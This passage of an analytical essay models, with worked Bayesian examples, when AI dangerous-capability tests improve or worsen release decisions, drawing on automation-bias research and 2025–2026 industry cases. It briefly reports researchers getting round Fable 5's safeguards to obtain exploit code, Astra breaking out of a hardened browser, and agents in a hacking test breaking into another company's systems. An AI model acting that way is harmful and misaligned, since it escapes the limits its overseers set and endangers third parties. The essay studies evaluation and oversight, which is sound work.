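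The combined sensitivity of three tests falls from 0.66 when $h=0$ to 0.3 when $h=0.7$. When more than about a third of dangerous models are undetectable by these tests, the combined sensitivity is below the break-even value of 5/9, and dropping the safeguards after three passes does harm. Adding more tests of the same kind has limited value, because the combined sensitivity can never exceed $1-h$. If $h$ is above 4/9, no number of passes can justify dropping the safeguards.

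A different kind of test can help much more. In the earlier case where the same 14 dangerous models pass all three tests, a fourth test with a larger token budget might catch half of them. The combined sensitivity would then rise to 0.65, and acting on four passes would be worth 0.17.

Labels make the mistake harder to notice. Three full reports would show the same token cap three times, while three labels show only three passes. (If a developer repeats a test until its model happens to pass, that is a different problem, because readers may never hear about the failures.)

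### Verdicts without thresholds

Several companies published safety verdicts in 2025 without the facts needed to interpret them. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model, which did well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. The company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them over its threshold. It didn't explain why it thought o3 was still under the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

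Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently enable people to complete the key stages of making such weapons. It supported this judgment with results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison and no threshold. When Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern for biological weapons, it mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

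The hacking results were similar. OpenAI wrote that its models couldn't solve enough professional-level challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Readers couldn't tell whether 70% was just below the threshold or far below it. The verdicts may all have been correct, but without knowing the threshold, readers can't estimate the test's sensitivity.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking of any AI safety test what the evaluators measured and what claims that supports. Batalis, a biochemist, gives the example of an experiment showing that treated cells contain less of some protein. This doesn't establish that the treatment reduced production, because the cells might be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own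 experiment has failed. Picking the capital of Laos from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane is also easier than naming it unprompted, so a multiple-choice test can make a model look more capable than it is.

Batalis stresses that this is not a criticism of the tests themselves, which can be well designed and still not support a broader claim. A test can show that the model didn't solve these tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but how far that result supports the claim that the model has no dangerous hacking ability depends on $s$.

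Some reports from 2026 give readers much more information. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI stated the limits of its tests, so readers can see that the model's failure on the industrial network is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. But AISI doesn't decide whether a company releases its model, so readers still need the company to say what result would have changed its decision.

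### The case for labels

The main advantage of a fixed line is that it can commit people to a decision before they know the result. A developer whose model has just failed a test has commercial reasons to find fault with the test. The institution described earlier, which explains away four failures in ten, gets a value of about −0.03 from the strong test. If it must use safeguards after any failure, the value rises back to 0.62. A label makes such a rule easier to enforce, because whether the model solved the tasks is harder to dispute than whether a score of 61 is worrying.

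Coarse results can also suit people who update too little, because they sometimes make worse decisions when they get more detail.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave a related justification for cut-offs. If researchers fix a cut-off in advance and act according to which side of it the result falls on, they limit how often they make a given kind of error in the long run. The cut-off isn't meant to measure how strong the evidence is. Helske's participants were asked only how confident they were, so this justification gave them no reason for a sudden drop in confidence at 0.05.

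A binding rule can also do harm. If it requires an institution to release every passing model without safeguards, and the test's sensitivity is 0.3, the institution is committed to losing 0.46 per model, and anyone who doubts the test will find it harder to object. An institution can avoid this commitment by making the rule binding only when a model fails.

A pass/fail label binds a company only if the company sets the threshold and decides which tests count before it sees the results. Anthropic wrote of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that scores on one biology test had become too high for the test to rule out danger. It left out this caveat when it reported on the Claude 4 models, saying only that they were below the test's threshold.

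## When a test replaces other judgement

A test can make decisions worse even when everyone reads it correctly, if the institution stops using a better source of evidence once it has the test. Suppose the institution in the worked example has a panel of experts who flag models as dangerous based on how they were built and what similar models can do. The panel flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. The institution then gets a free test that it knows has a sensitivity of 0.6.

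### One test with three values

When the institution relies on the experts alone, they flag 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 16 of the 80 harmless ones in a group of a hundred. A flagged model has a 0.5 probability of being dangerous, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the institution applies safeguards. An unflagged model has a probability of 4/68, or 0.059, which is below the threshold, so the institution releases it without them. The safeguards add 32 units of loss and the harm from the 4 dangerous models the experts missed adds 40, for a total of 72.

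If the institution uses only the test, 12 dangerous models fail, and the other 8 pass along with the 80 harmless ones. The probability that a model that passes is dangerous is 8/88, or 0.091, which is just low enough for the institution to drop safeguards on those models. The total loss is 92, with 12 from safeguards on the models that failed and 80 from harm by the dangerous models that passed.

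When the institution uses both the test and the experts, the 12 models that fail get safeguards whatever the experts think. Among the models that pass, the experts flag 80% of the 8 dangerous ones, or 6.4 on average, and 16 harmless ones. A flagged model that passes is dangerous with probability 6.4/22.4, or 0.286, so the institution keeps its safeguards. The probability for an unflagged model that passes is 1.6/65.6, or 0.024, so the institution drops its safeguards.

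| Basis for the decision | Models given safeguards | Dangerous models released without them | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Experts alone | 32 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Test alone | 12 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Both | 34.4 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

The test is worth $1-0.92=0.08$ compared with having nothing, $0.72-0.50=0.22$ as an addition to the experts, and $0.72-0.92=-0.20$ as a replacement for them. Good's theorem still holds, because it compares deciding with and without a piece of information while the reasoner keeps everything else they know. An institution that replaces its experts with a test loses the experts' opinion, so the theorem doesn't apply to that change.

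The figure for using both sources assumes that the experts and the test err independently, so the experts are as likely to flag a dangerous model the test missed as one it caught. If the test caught only models that the experts would have flagged anyway, the loss would stay at 0.72. If it caught all 4 of the models they miss, the loss would fall to 0.36. The −0.20 doesn't depend on this assumption, because a replacement never uses the two sources together.

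The test alone is better than the experts alone only if its sensitivity, $s$, is above about 0.71. Acting on the test alone has an expected loss of $2-1.8s$ per model, compared with 0.72 for the experts. If $s$ is between 0.56 and 0.71, the test is better than nothing but worse than the experts. The strong test, with a sensitivity of 0.9, could replace them without increasing the expected loss. Even a model the experts flagged has only a 0.091 probability of being dangerous if it passes this test, so their opinion no longer affects the decision.

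Overrating a test can therefore cause losses in another way. An institution that believes $s$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will drop the safeguards after every pass, even if the experts have flagged the model. Although it combines both sources by Bayes' rule, its decision depends only on the test result, and it loses 1.46 per model instead of 0.72. If the institution knew that the sensitivity was 0.3, the test would be worth 0.11 as an addition to the experts, although it is worth nothing on its own. It would catch some of the dangerous models that the experts would otherwise release.

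### Why institutions make the swap

A score is easier to defend than an opinion. If a model later does harm, a manager who followed the testing procedure can point to the result, while one who overruled it on an expert's hunch has to justify relying on that hunch. Scores are also useful in arguments between people who don't trust each other. Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise critical of capability tests, think the tests can give governments and companies a shared reference point when they negotiate over safety requirements.

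Responsibility can also pass to the procedure without anyone deciding that it should. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes doctors who accept an automated system's advice and stop looking for other evidence, perhaps because they feel that the decision is now the machine's. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, the medical counterpart of a pass. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly describes how software that warns of prescribing errors can replace the doctor's own checks instead of adding to them. According to *Check the box!*, making people answer for the accuracy of their decisions reduced this over-reliance in flight simulations, but having them work in crews did not.

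Money and staff time are limited too. The few people who know enough about biological weapons to judge a model are often the people a developer would ask to write the test and check the transcripts.

So replacement can happen by degrees. Suppose the experts stay on the panel but look less carefully at models that have passed. If they flag a share $d$ of the dangerous models that pass, and still flag 20% of the harmless ones, the loss per hundred models is

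$$12+(8d+16)+80(1-d)=108-72d$$

With $d=0.8$, this loss is 50.4, as before. It rises to 72, the loss with no test, when $d$ falls to 0.5. The test catches 12 of the 20 dangerous models by itself, but that benefit disappears if its passes lower the experts' detection rate from 80% to 50%. Researchers have measured drops of this kind in mammography.

### When the aid misses a cancer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which the recommendation came from a program that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty professional readers looked at 60 cases with the program's marks, and a second group of 19 readers looked at the same cases without them. Thirty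 of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately chose a set in which the program missed 20 of those cancers.

When the program had left a cancer completely unmarked, readers with the aid made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. When it had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% with the aid and 66% without. The readers with the aid relied on it too much, even though they had been told to look at the films normally before looking at the marks.

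The readers had reason to trust the program. All of them had taken part in an earlier trial in which it caught about two thirds of the cancers or more, and nobody told them it would catch only a third this time. An institution that overestimates its test is in much the same position. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the program had missed no more of the cancers, proportionally, than before.

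Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. Some of the cancers may also have been invisible on the films. When the researchers excluded six that probably were, the figures for unmarked cancers became 33% with the aid and 54% without it.

In the worked example, if the experts' detection rate on passed models fell in the same proportion as the drop from 46% to 21%, and their false alarms halved, as the readers' did on unmarked normal cases, the loss would be 0.74, slightly worse than having no test. With the corrected figures, it would be about 0.65, which is better than having no test. There is no particular reason to expect AI experts to react exactly as mammogram readers did, but a drop of realistic size can remove most or all of a test's value.

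AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study, a pilot by a University of Nottingham team published in July 2026. The same ten readers interpreted cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the tool had missed the cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed only small changes in how they looked at these cases, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second. This suggests that many readers looked at the image much as before but judged what they saw differently, although a small loss of attention to the right part of the image could matter a lot. The tool's false alarms didn't mislead readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it.

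Wrong suggestions can mislead people more when the system has just been right several times. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. No AI had produced the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

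An average can hide these effects. In the trial before Alberdi's study, the marking program showed no significant effect on the overall performance of 50 readers over 180 cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the same data and found that the program helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones. A mediocre test may therefore do the most harm in institutions with good experts.

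### Radiologists who leaned too little

The most detailed experiment found nearly the opposite. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of the two sources would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

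The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their estimates became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%. The AI's predictions made their estimates more accurate when they ruled out a disease with confidence, and less accurate when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, one of which is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88, where 1 means counting the evidence in full. This mistake could not have made them worse off by itself, for the same reason that under-updating is safe when the choice is between some information and none.

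The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a clear shadow and expect the AI to give a 60% chance of disease, but it gives 30%. Since that prediction already takes the shadow into account, it should lower the radiologist's estimate. But 30% is still higher than the usual rate of the disease, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent counts it as further evidence that the patient is ill. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when it should have lowered them.

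For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Combining the two is better only when people can do it properly, so the figure of 0.50 in the worked example is correct only if the institution can.

### What the reviews find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The result depended heavily on which of them was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, with the same set-up, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a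 task also know when to trust the AI.

By that pattern, an institution whose experts are better than its test should gain from using both. But *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments like these give people too little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Institutions that test for dangerous capabilities may also get too little chance to learn when to rely on their tests, since they seldom find out whether a model that passed was dangerous.

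Reviews of automation bias mostly report that people rely too much on automated systems. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites a 2012 review of 74 papers that called the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". The article also describes an exception. In three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm's. This comparison doesn't show whether they trusted both sources too much.

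Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 more recent studies with nearly 20,000 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They found that explaining the AI's advice often failed to reduce the bias, but getting people to put more effort into verifying the advice helped. Earlier work they cite found that the bias was worse when advice was hard to verify. A pass on a long hacking test is very hard to verify, because the reader would have to elicit the model's abilities better than the evaluators did.

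An aid can still do more good than harm overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography participants became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. With effects of that size, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly three quarters of cases before people did better without it.

### What could capability tests displace?

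A test may replace threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm with a model and how. If evaluators skip that step, they may measure the wrong skill. Gekker and colleagues point out that an employee who attacks his own power company hardly needs help finding out about the target, but does need help moving from one computer to another inside its network. A test of how well a model gathers information about a target could therefore have very low sensitivity to the danger, however well the evaluators elicited that skill.

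Another is expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate the probability that a model could help someone do serious harm. (This is different from eliciting a model's abilities.) Specialists can consider things that no task measured. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model with partial skill at each step of an attack might learn what it lacks while carrying it out, so failing every step in a test doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

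Trends across models can expose a bad test. If hacking horizons have been doubling about every five months, and a new model scores below its predecessor from five months ago, the most likely explanation may be faulty elicitation. Someone who looks only at the new score would miss this and conclude that the model had passed easily. A low hacking score is also suspicious when a model has become much better at programming, because it has probably become better at hacking too.

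These sources differ in how much they add to a test. Neither threat modelling nor a test will reveal a danger that nobody thought of, and Barnett and Thiergart expect threat models to overlook some. A trend built from tests with the same small token budget has the same shortfall as those tests. Caution based on a model's general ability is less precise, but its errors are more likely to be independent of the test's, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone ran the dangerous capability test.

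Officially, developers combine these sources. At OpenAI, a score goes to the safety leaders and is not the sole basis for the decision. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 did so because of both inconclusive test results and general caution. Gekker and colleagues want an institution to settle, before designing a test, whether it will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will analyse the result or an automatic system will issue a verdict. Outsiders can't easily identify clear cases of a test replacing other judgement, because companies rarely publish what their experts thought before they saw the score.

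### How good is the judgement?

Unaided judgement may, however, be much worse than the experts' judgement in the example. People scored 55% on the fake hotel reviews, and even the radiologists varied enormously. Developers' own experts also work for companies that want to release their models. When a company gives a verdict without its reasons, as OpenAI did for o3, outsiders can't tell whether it rests on sound expertise or wishful thinking. A published test at least leaves a record that others can check.

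The objection is right about replacing the experts with the test. If the experts still flag 20% of harmless models but flag fewer than about 69% of dangerous ones, an institution that relies on a single source does better with the test that has a sensitivity of 0.6. If the experts flag only half of the dangerous models, an institution that relies on them loses 1.26 per model, and switching to the test would reduce that loss by 0.34.

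Even these experts are worth keeping alongside the test. If their errors are independent of the test's, using both reduces the loss from 0.92 to 0.72, because the experts catch half of the dangerous models that pass the test. They would add nothing if commercial pressure made them approve every model that passed.

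## What would have been decided without the test

The over-trusted test was worth −0.46 because the institution would otherwise have put strong safeguards on every model. Suppose instead that it would have released every model without them, perhaps because a competitor was about to launch. Out of a hundred models, the 20 dangerous ones would then do 200 units of harm, which is a loss of 2 per model. With the test, the institution puts safeguards on the 6 dangerous models that fail and releases the other 94, as it would have done anyway. Its loss is 1.46, as before, so the value of the test is

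$$2-1.46=0.54$$

The sensitivity is still 0.3 and the readers are still overconfident, but the test now improves decisions. The 14 dangerous models that pass do as much harm as before, but they would have done the same harm without the test.

When an institution would release a model without the test, trusting a pass too much does no damage, because a pass doesn't change the decision. Suppose an institution puts the probability of danger at 0.08, which is too low. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so it releases by default. A pass lowers its estimate further, whatever sensitivity it assumes, so it still releases. Only a failed test changes the decision, and in the worked example every model that fails is dangerous.

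Often nobody knows what the institution would have done. If $q$ is the probability that it would have used strong safeguards without the test, the value of the over-trusted test is

$$q\times(-0.46)+(1-q)\times 0.54=0.54-q$$

The test does harm on average if $q$ is above 0.54. For an institution that always acts on the result, the same calculation with any sensitivity $s$ gives $1.8s-q$.

| Sensitivity | Value if the default is safeguards | Value if the default is release | The test does harm if $q$ is above |
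|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.08 | never |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.62 | never |

The default affects how much the test helps, but it affects whether the test helps at all only if the sensitivity is below 5/9.

With a prior $p$, a harm $L$ and safeguards that cost $c$, the break-even value of $q$ is

$$\frac{ps(L-c)}{pL-c}$$

For the test with a sensitivity of 0.3, this falls from 0.54 at a harm of 10 to 0.31 at a harm of 100, and it approaches 0.3 as the harm grows. When a missed model would do enormous harm, the cost of safeguards hardly matters, so the test helps only if it protects the public from a larger share of the dangerous models ($s$) than the default does ($q$).

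### Caution about the right models

These formulas assume that the default is no more cautious about dangerous models than about harmless ones. The panel of experts in the previous section was much more cautious about dangerous models. It flagged 32 models in a hundred, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones, so $q$ was 0.32 and the formula $0.54-q$ gives the over-trusted test a value of 0.22. The test actually raised the loss from 0.72 to 1.46, so its value was −0.74.

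To correct the formula, let $q_D$ be the probability that the institution would have protected a dangerous model without the test, and $q_H$ the same for a harmless one. The value is then

$$1.8\,(s-q_D)+0.8\,q_H$$

The first term compares how many dangerous models the test catches with how many the default would have caught. The second is the benefit of no longer putting safeguards on harmless models.

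A company can also be cautious about the wrong models. It might be least willing to hold back its most capable model, because that model will earn the most. If, without the test, it would have protected 32 models in a hundred but only 4 of the 20 dangerous ones, the over-trusted test is worth 0.46. The test's value depends most on how the company would have treated the dangerous models, so knowing that it is generally cautious isn't enough.

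### Who has to prove what

Some critics who want much tighter limits on AI argue that capability tests do harm by reversing the burden of proof. Leading researchers have warned of human extinction from AI but disagree widely about how likely it is and how to prevent it, so the critics say a company should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. Under capability testing, development goes ahead unless someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. The evaluators can't supply the missing proof of safety either. AISI, for example, says that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

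The critics also argue that testing can only work if the law requires outside audits and makes companies act on bad results. The evaluator Apollo Research lists both among the assumptions behind its work, and the critics say that neither holds. They say that tests have taken people and money that could have gone into campaigning for such laws, and that no outside evaluation has ever led to a model being blocked, delayed or restricted before release. They also argue that evaluators aren't independent. Companies control evaluators' access to models, staff move between companies and evaluators, and evaluators who worry about extinction rarely mention it in public, which officials may take as a sign that there is no urgency.

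The lack of independence could also lower a test's sensitivity. METR's chief executive has said that in its early work, confidentiality agreements left METR without formal permission to warn anyone about what it found. If a test catches 60% of dangerous models, but readers hear about only half of the models it catches and treat silence as a pass, its effective sensitivity is 30%.

If a company must prove that its model is safe, $q$ is 1, because a model without evidence gets safeguards. If the public must prove that the model is dangerous, $q$ is 0. The critics' conclusion about weak tests is correct if, without testing, companies would have to prove safety. But that comparison uses the $q$ for a world without any capability testing, which may be quite different from the $q$ for one more test today, when capability testing already exists.

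Suppose that a law requiring strong safeguards on every model would pass with probability $r_0$ if nobody ran capability tests, and with probability $r_1$ if people did. Without the law, developers release every untested model without safeguards, and where there are tests they trust every pass. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the whole practice of testing is worth

$$0.54-r_0+0.46\,r_1$$

If testing doesn't affect the law's chances, it never makes the expected outcome worse. If the law had only a 30% chance to begin with, testing is worth having even if it reduces that chance to zero. If the law had a 70% chance, testing makes the expected outcome worse when it reduces the chance to below about 35%. If the harm is 100 instead of 10, a fall from 70% to 56% is enough to make it worse. The critics therefore need to show that a strict law was fairly likely without testing and that testing made it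 a good deal less likely. The second claim is harder to support, because where people chose to work doesn't show what Parliament or Congress would have done without testing.

### Laws, evaluators and the default of release

The EU, California, New York, Texas and South Korea have all passed laws on AI, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks. According to Anthropic (2026), the laws in California and New York and the EU's codes have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. So some regulation exists, but a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a rule that blocks a model's release until someone has shown it to be safe.

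Another reply is that the burden of proof was never on the companies. In most countries people may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so anyone who wants a restriction has to make the case for it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) starts from the premise that the US administration lacked the authority to make developers submit models for vetting, and proposes a voluntary system. If $q$ was close to 0 all along, testing can't have lowered it much.

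The history of American drug regulation partly supports this view. From 1938, a company had to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if officials didn't object within a set period. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law required companies to show that a drug also worked and to wait for approval, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because officials hadn't objected. The government already had staff who could judge the evidence, which presumably made the stricter rule easier to adopt.

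The third reply is that a law against releasing dangerous models needs people who can tell which models are dangerous. If legislators are reluctant to pass a rule that nobody can apply, testing makes the law more likely to pass. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a similar point about the president's June 2026 executive order. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but it also sets up a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a mandatory system would need such a benchmark.

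On the other hand, an official who hears that this year's model can't cause a catastrophe may stop paying attention, and later wish that someone had pressed harder. Reassured developers may also take more risks. Nobody seems to have measured whether tests have made strict laws more or less likely, so the dispute about $r_0$ and $r_1$ still rests mostly on political judgement.

Others doubt that test results change decisions at all, in which case a test is worth 0 under either default. One objection, from 2024, is that people design tests without deciding what to do about a bad result. On this view, a good test must be rigorous and informative across a wide range of ability, not only near one threshold. It must also measure something plainly worrying, such as hacking, and lead to a useful response. Demonstrations, new releases and near-disasters would probably influence people more than scores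 do. By 2025, some close readers of the companies' reports also expected the results to have little effect on safeguards or releases.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had never used on a model before. They included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. Its policy required them if a model reached a set level of capability, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that level.

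On paper, this rule puts the burden of proof on the company, because a model gets safeguards unless the evidence rules the danger out. Under such a rule, trusting a pass too much does harm, since a pass can only remove protections. Opus 4 didn't get a clear pass, so its tests couldn't cause this harm. The riskier decisions were those on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged not to need the stronger safeguards.

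It is also unclear how much the Opus 4 tests affected Anthropic's decision to use the safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had started preparing them after Sonnet 3.7, because it expected some model in the near future to need them. Anthropic might well have used them on Opus 4 whatever the tests found. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that has reached the threshold and one that Anthropic treats as if it had. There was no difference for users of Opus 4, since the safeguards were the same in both cases.

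But the difference mattered to Anthropic's attempts to persuade others. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to convince other companies and governments to act. The February 2026 version of its policy says this mostly didn't happen, because its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They could pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

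The same inconclusive results therefore led to opposite decisions, depending on the default. Anthropic's default was caution, so it adopted safeguards. Other companies and governments did nothing by default, and the results gave them little reason to act.

Anthropic says it could implement these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. In the worked example, expected harm without safeguards is 2 per model, so releasing without them becomes the better default if they cost more than 2. A weak test is then harmless, and it can still help by finding a few of the models that justify the expense. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

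### Restrictions in 2026

Test results clearly drove one decision that spring. Anthropic found during testing that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Because of these findings, it decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its report that this decision did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that test results don't matter.

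In May, Fortune (2026) reported that worries about Mythos had pushed the Trump administration towards examining the most advanced models before release, a kind of oversight it had opposed. An executive order on 2 June set up a voluntary framework for doing so. The original evidence came from tests, but officials were probably reacting to vivid examples of what the model could do rather than to a score.

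Anthropic withdrew two models later that month for a different reason. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

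According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. This was a test of sorts, but it showed a gap in the safeguards and didn't measure a new dangerous capability. But in planned tests during the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

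Anthropic afterwards gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the demonstration was very weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, because models already on sale would have produced it too. Anthropic is not a neutral source, though. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the company had refused to fix the problem before the controls were imposed, and he denied that the controls had anything to do with its earlier disputes with the government.

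The controls ended on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes this as the end of a weekslong ban. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Government researchers had also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic doesn't say how much this finding influenced the decision to lift the controls. But the models were off the market by default from 12 June, so a reassuring result could lift a restriction, whereas before the launch it could only have left things as they were.

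OpenAI didn't rely on a passing result when deciding how to release GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a complete attack without help, so OpenAI rated it below the "Critical" level for hacking. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) still announced stronger safeguards and a gradual release, partly because benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. The government, which had seen the model's capabilities in advance, also asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners.

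OpenAI's next model, Astra, is the clearest case of a test result leading to restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, because of new test results and expert assessments, the company could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet tighter security rules. In further testing, Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the score was inconclusive because OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take control of the computer running it.

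In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The model still went on sale on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI separately paused some of its training for two weeks after a real incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

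Mythos Preview and Astra would probably have reached the public sooner or with fewer limits if nobody had tested them, which contradicts the strongest form of the doubt about test results. These cases don't quite refute the critics' claim that no outside evaluation has ever held a model back, because the tests were mainly the companies' own. The government's review of GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to being an exception. The prediction that demonstrations and accidents would influence people more than scores was also fairly accurate, judging by what prompted the June order, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and OpenAI's training pause.

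Every restriction that came from a capability test followed a worrying or inconclusive result. The loss of 0.46 comes only from passes, and the decisions that follow a pass attract much less attention. If a developer dropped safeguards in 2026 because it trusted a weak test, outsiders might not have noticed.

The American default may also be changing. The June order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides in practice when the most powerful models can be released. The think tank is critical of the administration, but OpenAI did wait for government approval before releasing GPT-5.6 widely in July. If officials will hold back a model until they are satisfied with it, $q$ has risen. The same weak test that was useful when every model went on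 sale anyway could then do harm.

### Randomising the test

Doctors have answered the same question with experiments. The pulmonary artery catheter is a thin tube that doctors thread through a vein and the heart into the artery leading to the lungs. They use its measurements of pressure and blood flow to help decide how much fluid and which drugs to give. The catheter does not treat anything itself, so it can help a patient only by improving decisions.

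Doctors in intensive care units used the catheter for decades, assuming that more information must be better. Then in 1996 Alfred Connors and colleagues studied 5,735 critically ill patients in American hospitals and found that those with a catheter were more likely to die within 30 days, even after adjusting for how ill they were. But doctors tend to use a catheter when they are most worried, and no adjustment is certain to account for everything that worried them. A comparison of tested and untested AI models would have the same flaw, since developers test hardest where they expect danger.

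The PAC-Man trial, which Sheila Harvey and colleagues published in 2005, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 1,041 patients in 65 British intensive care units to treatment with or without a catheter. The doctors treated both groups as they thought best, and some units could use other devices to monitor blood flow in the patients without a catheter. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding the catheter to the care that patients would otherwise have received, including the effect of the mistakes that ordinary doctors make in reading it.

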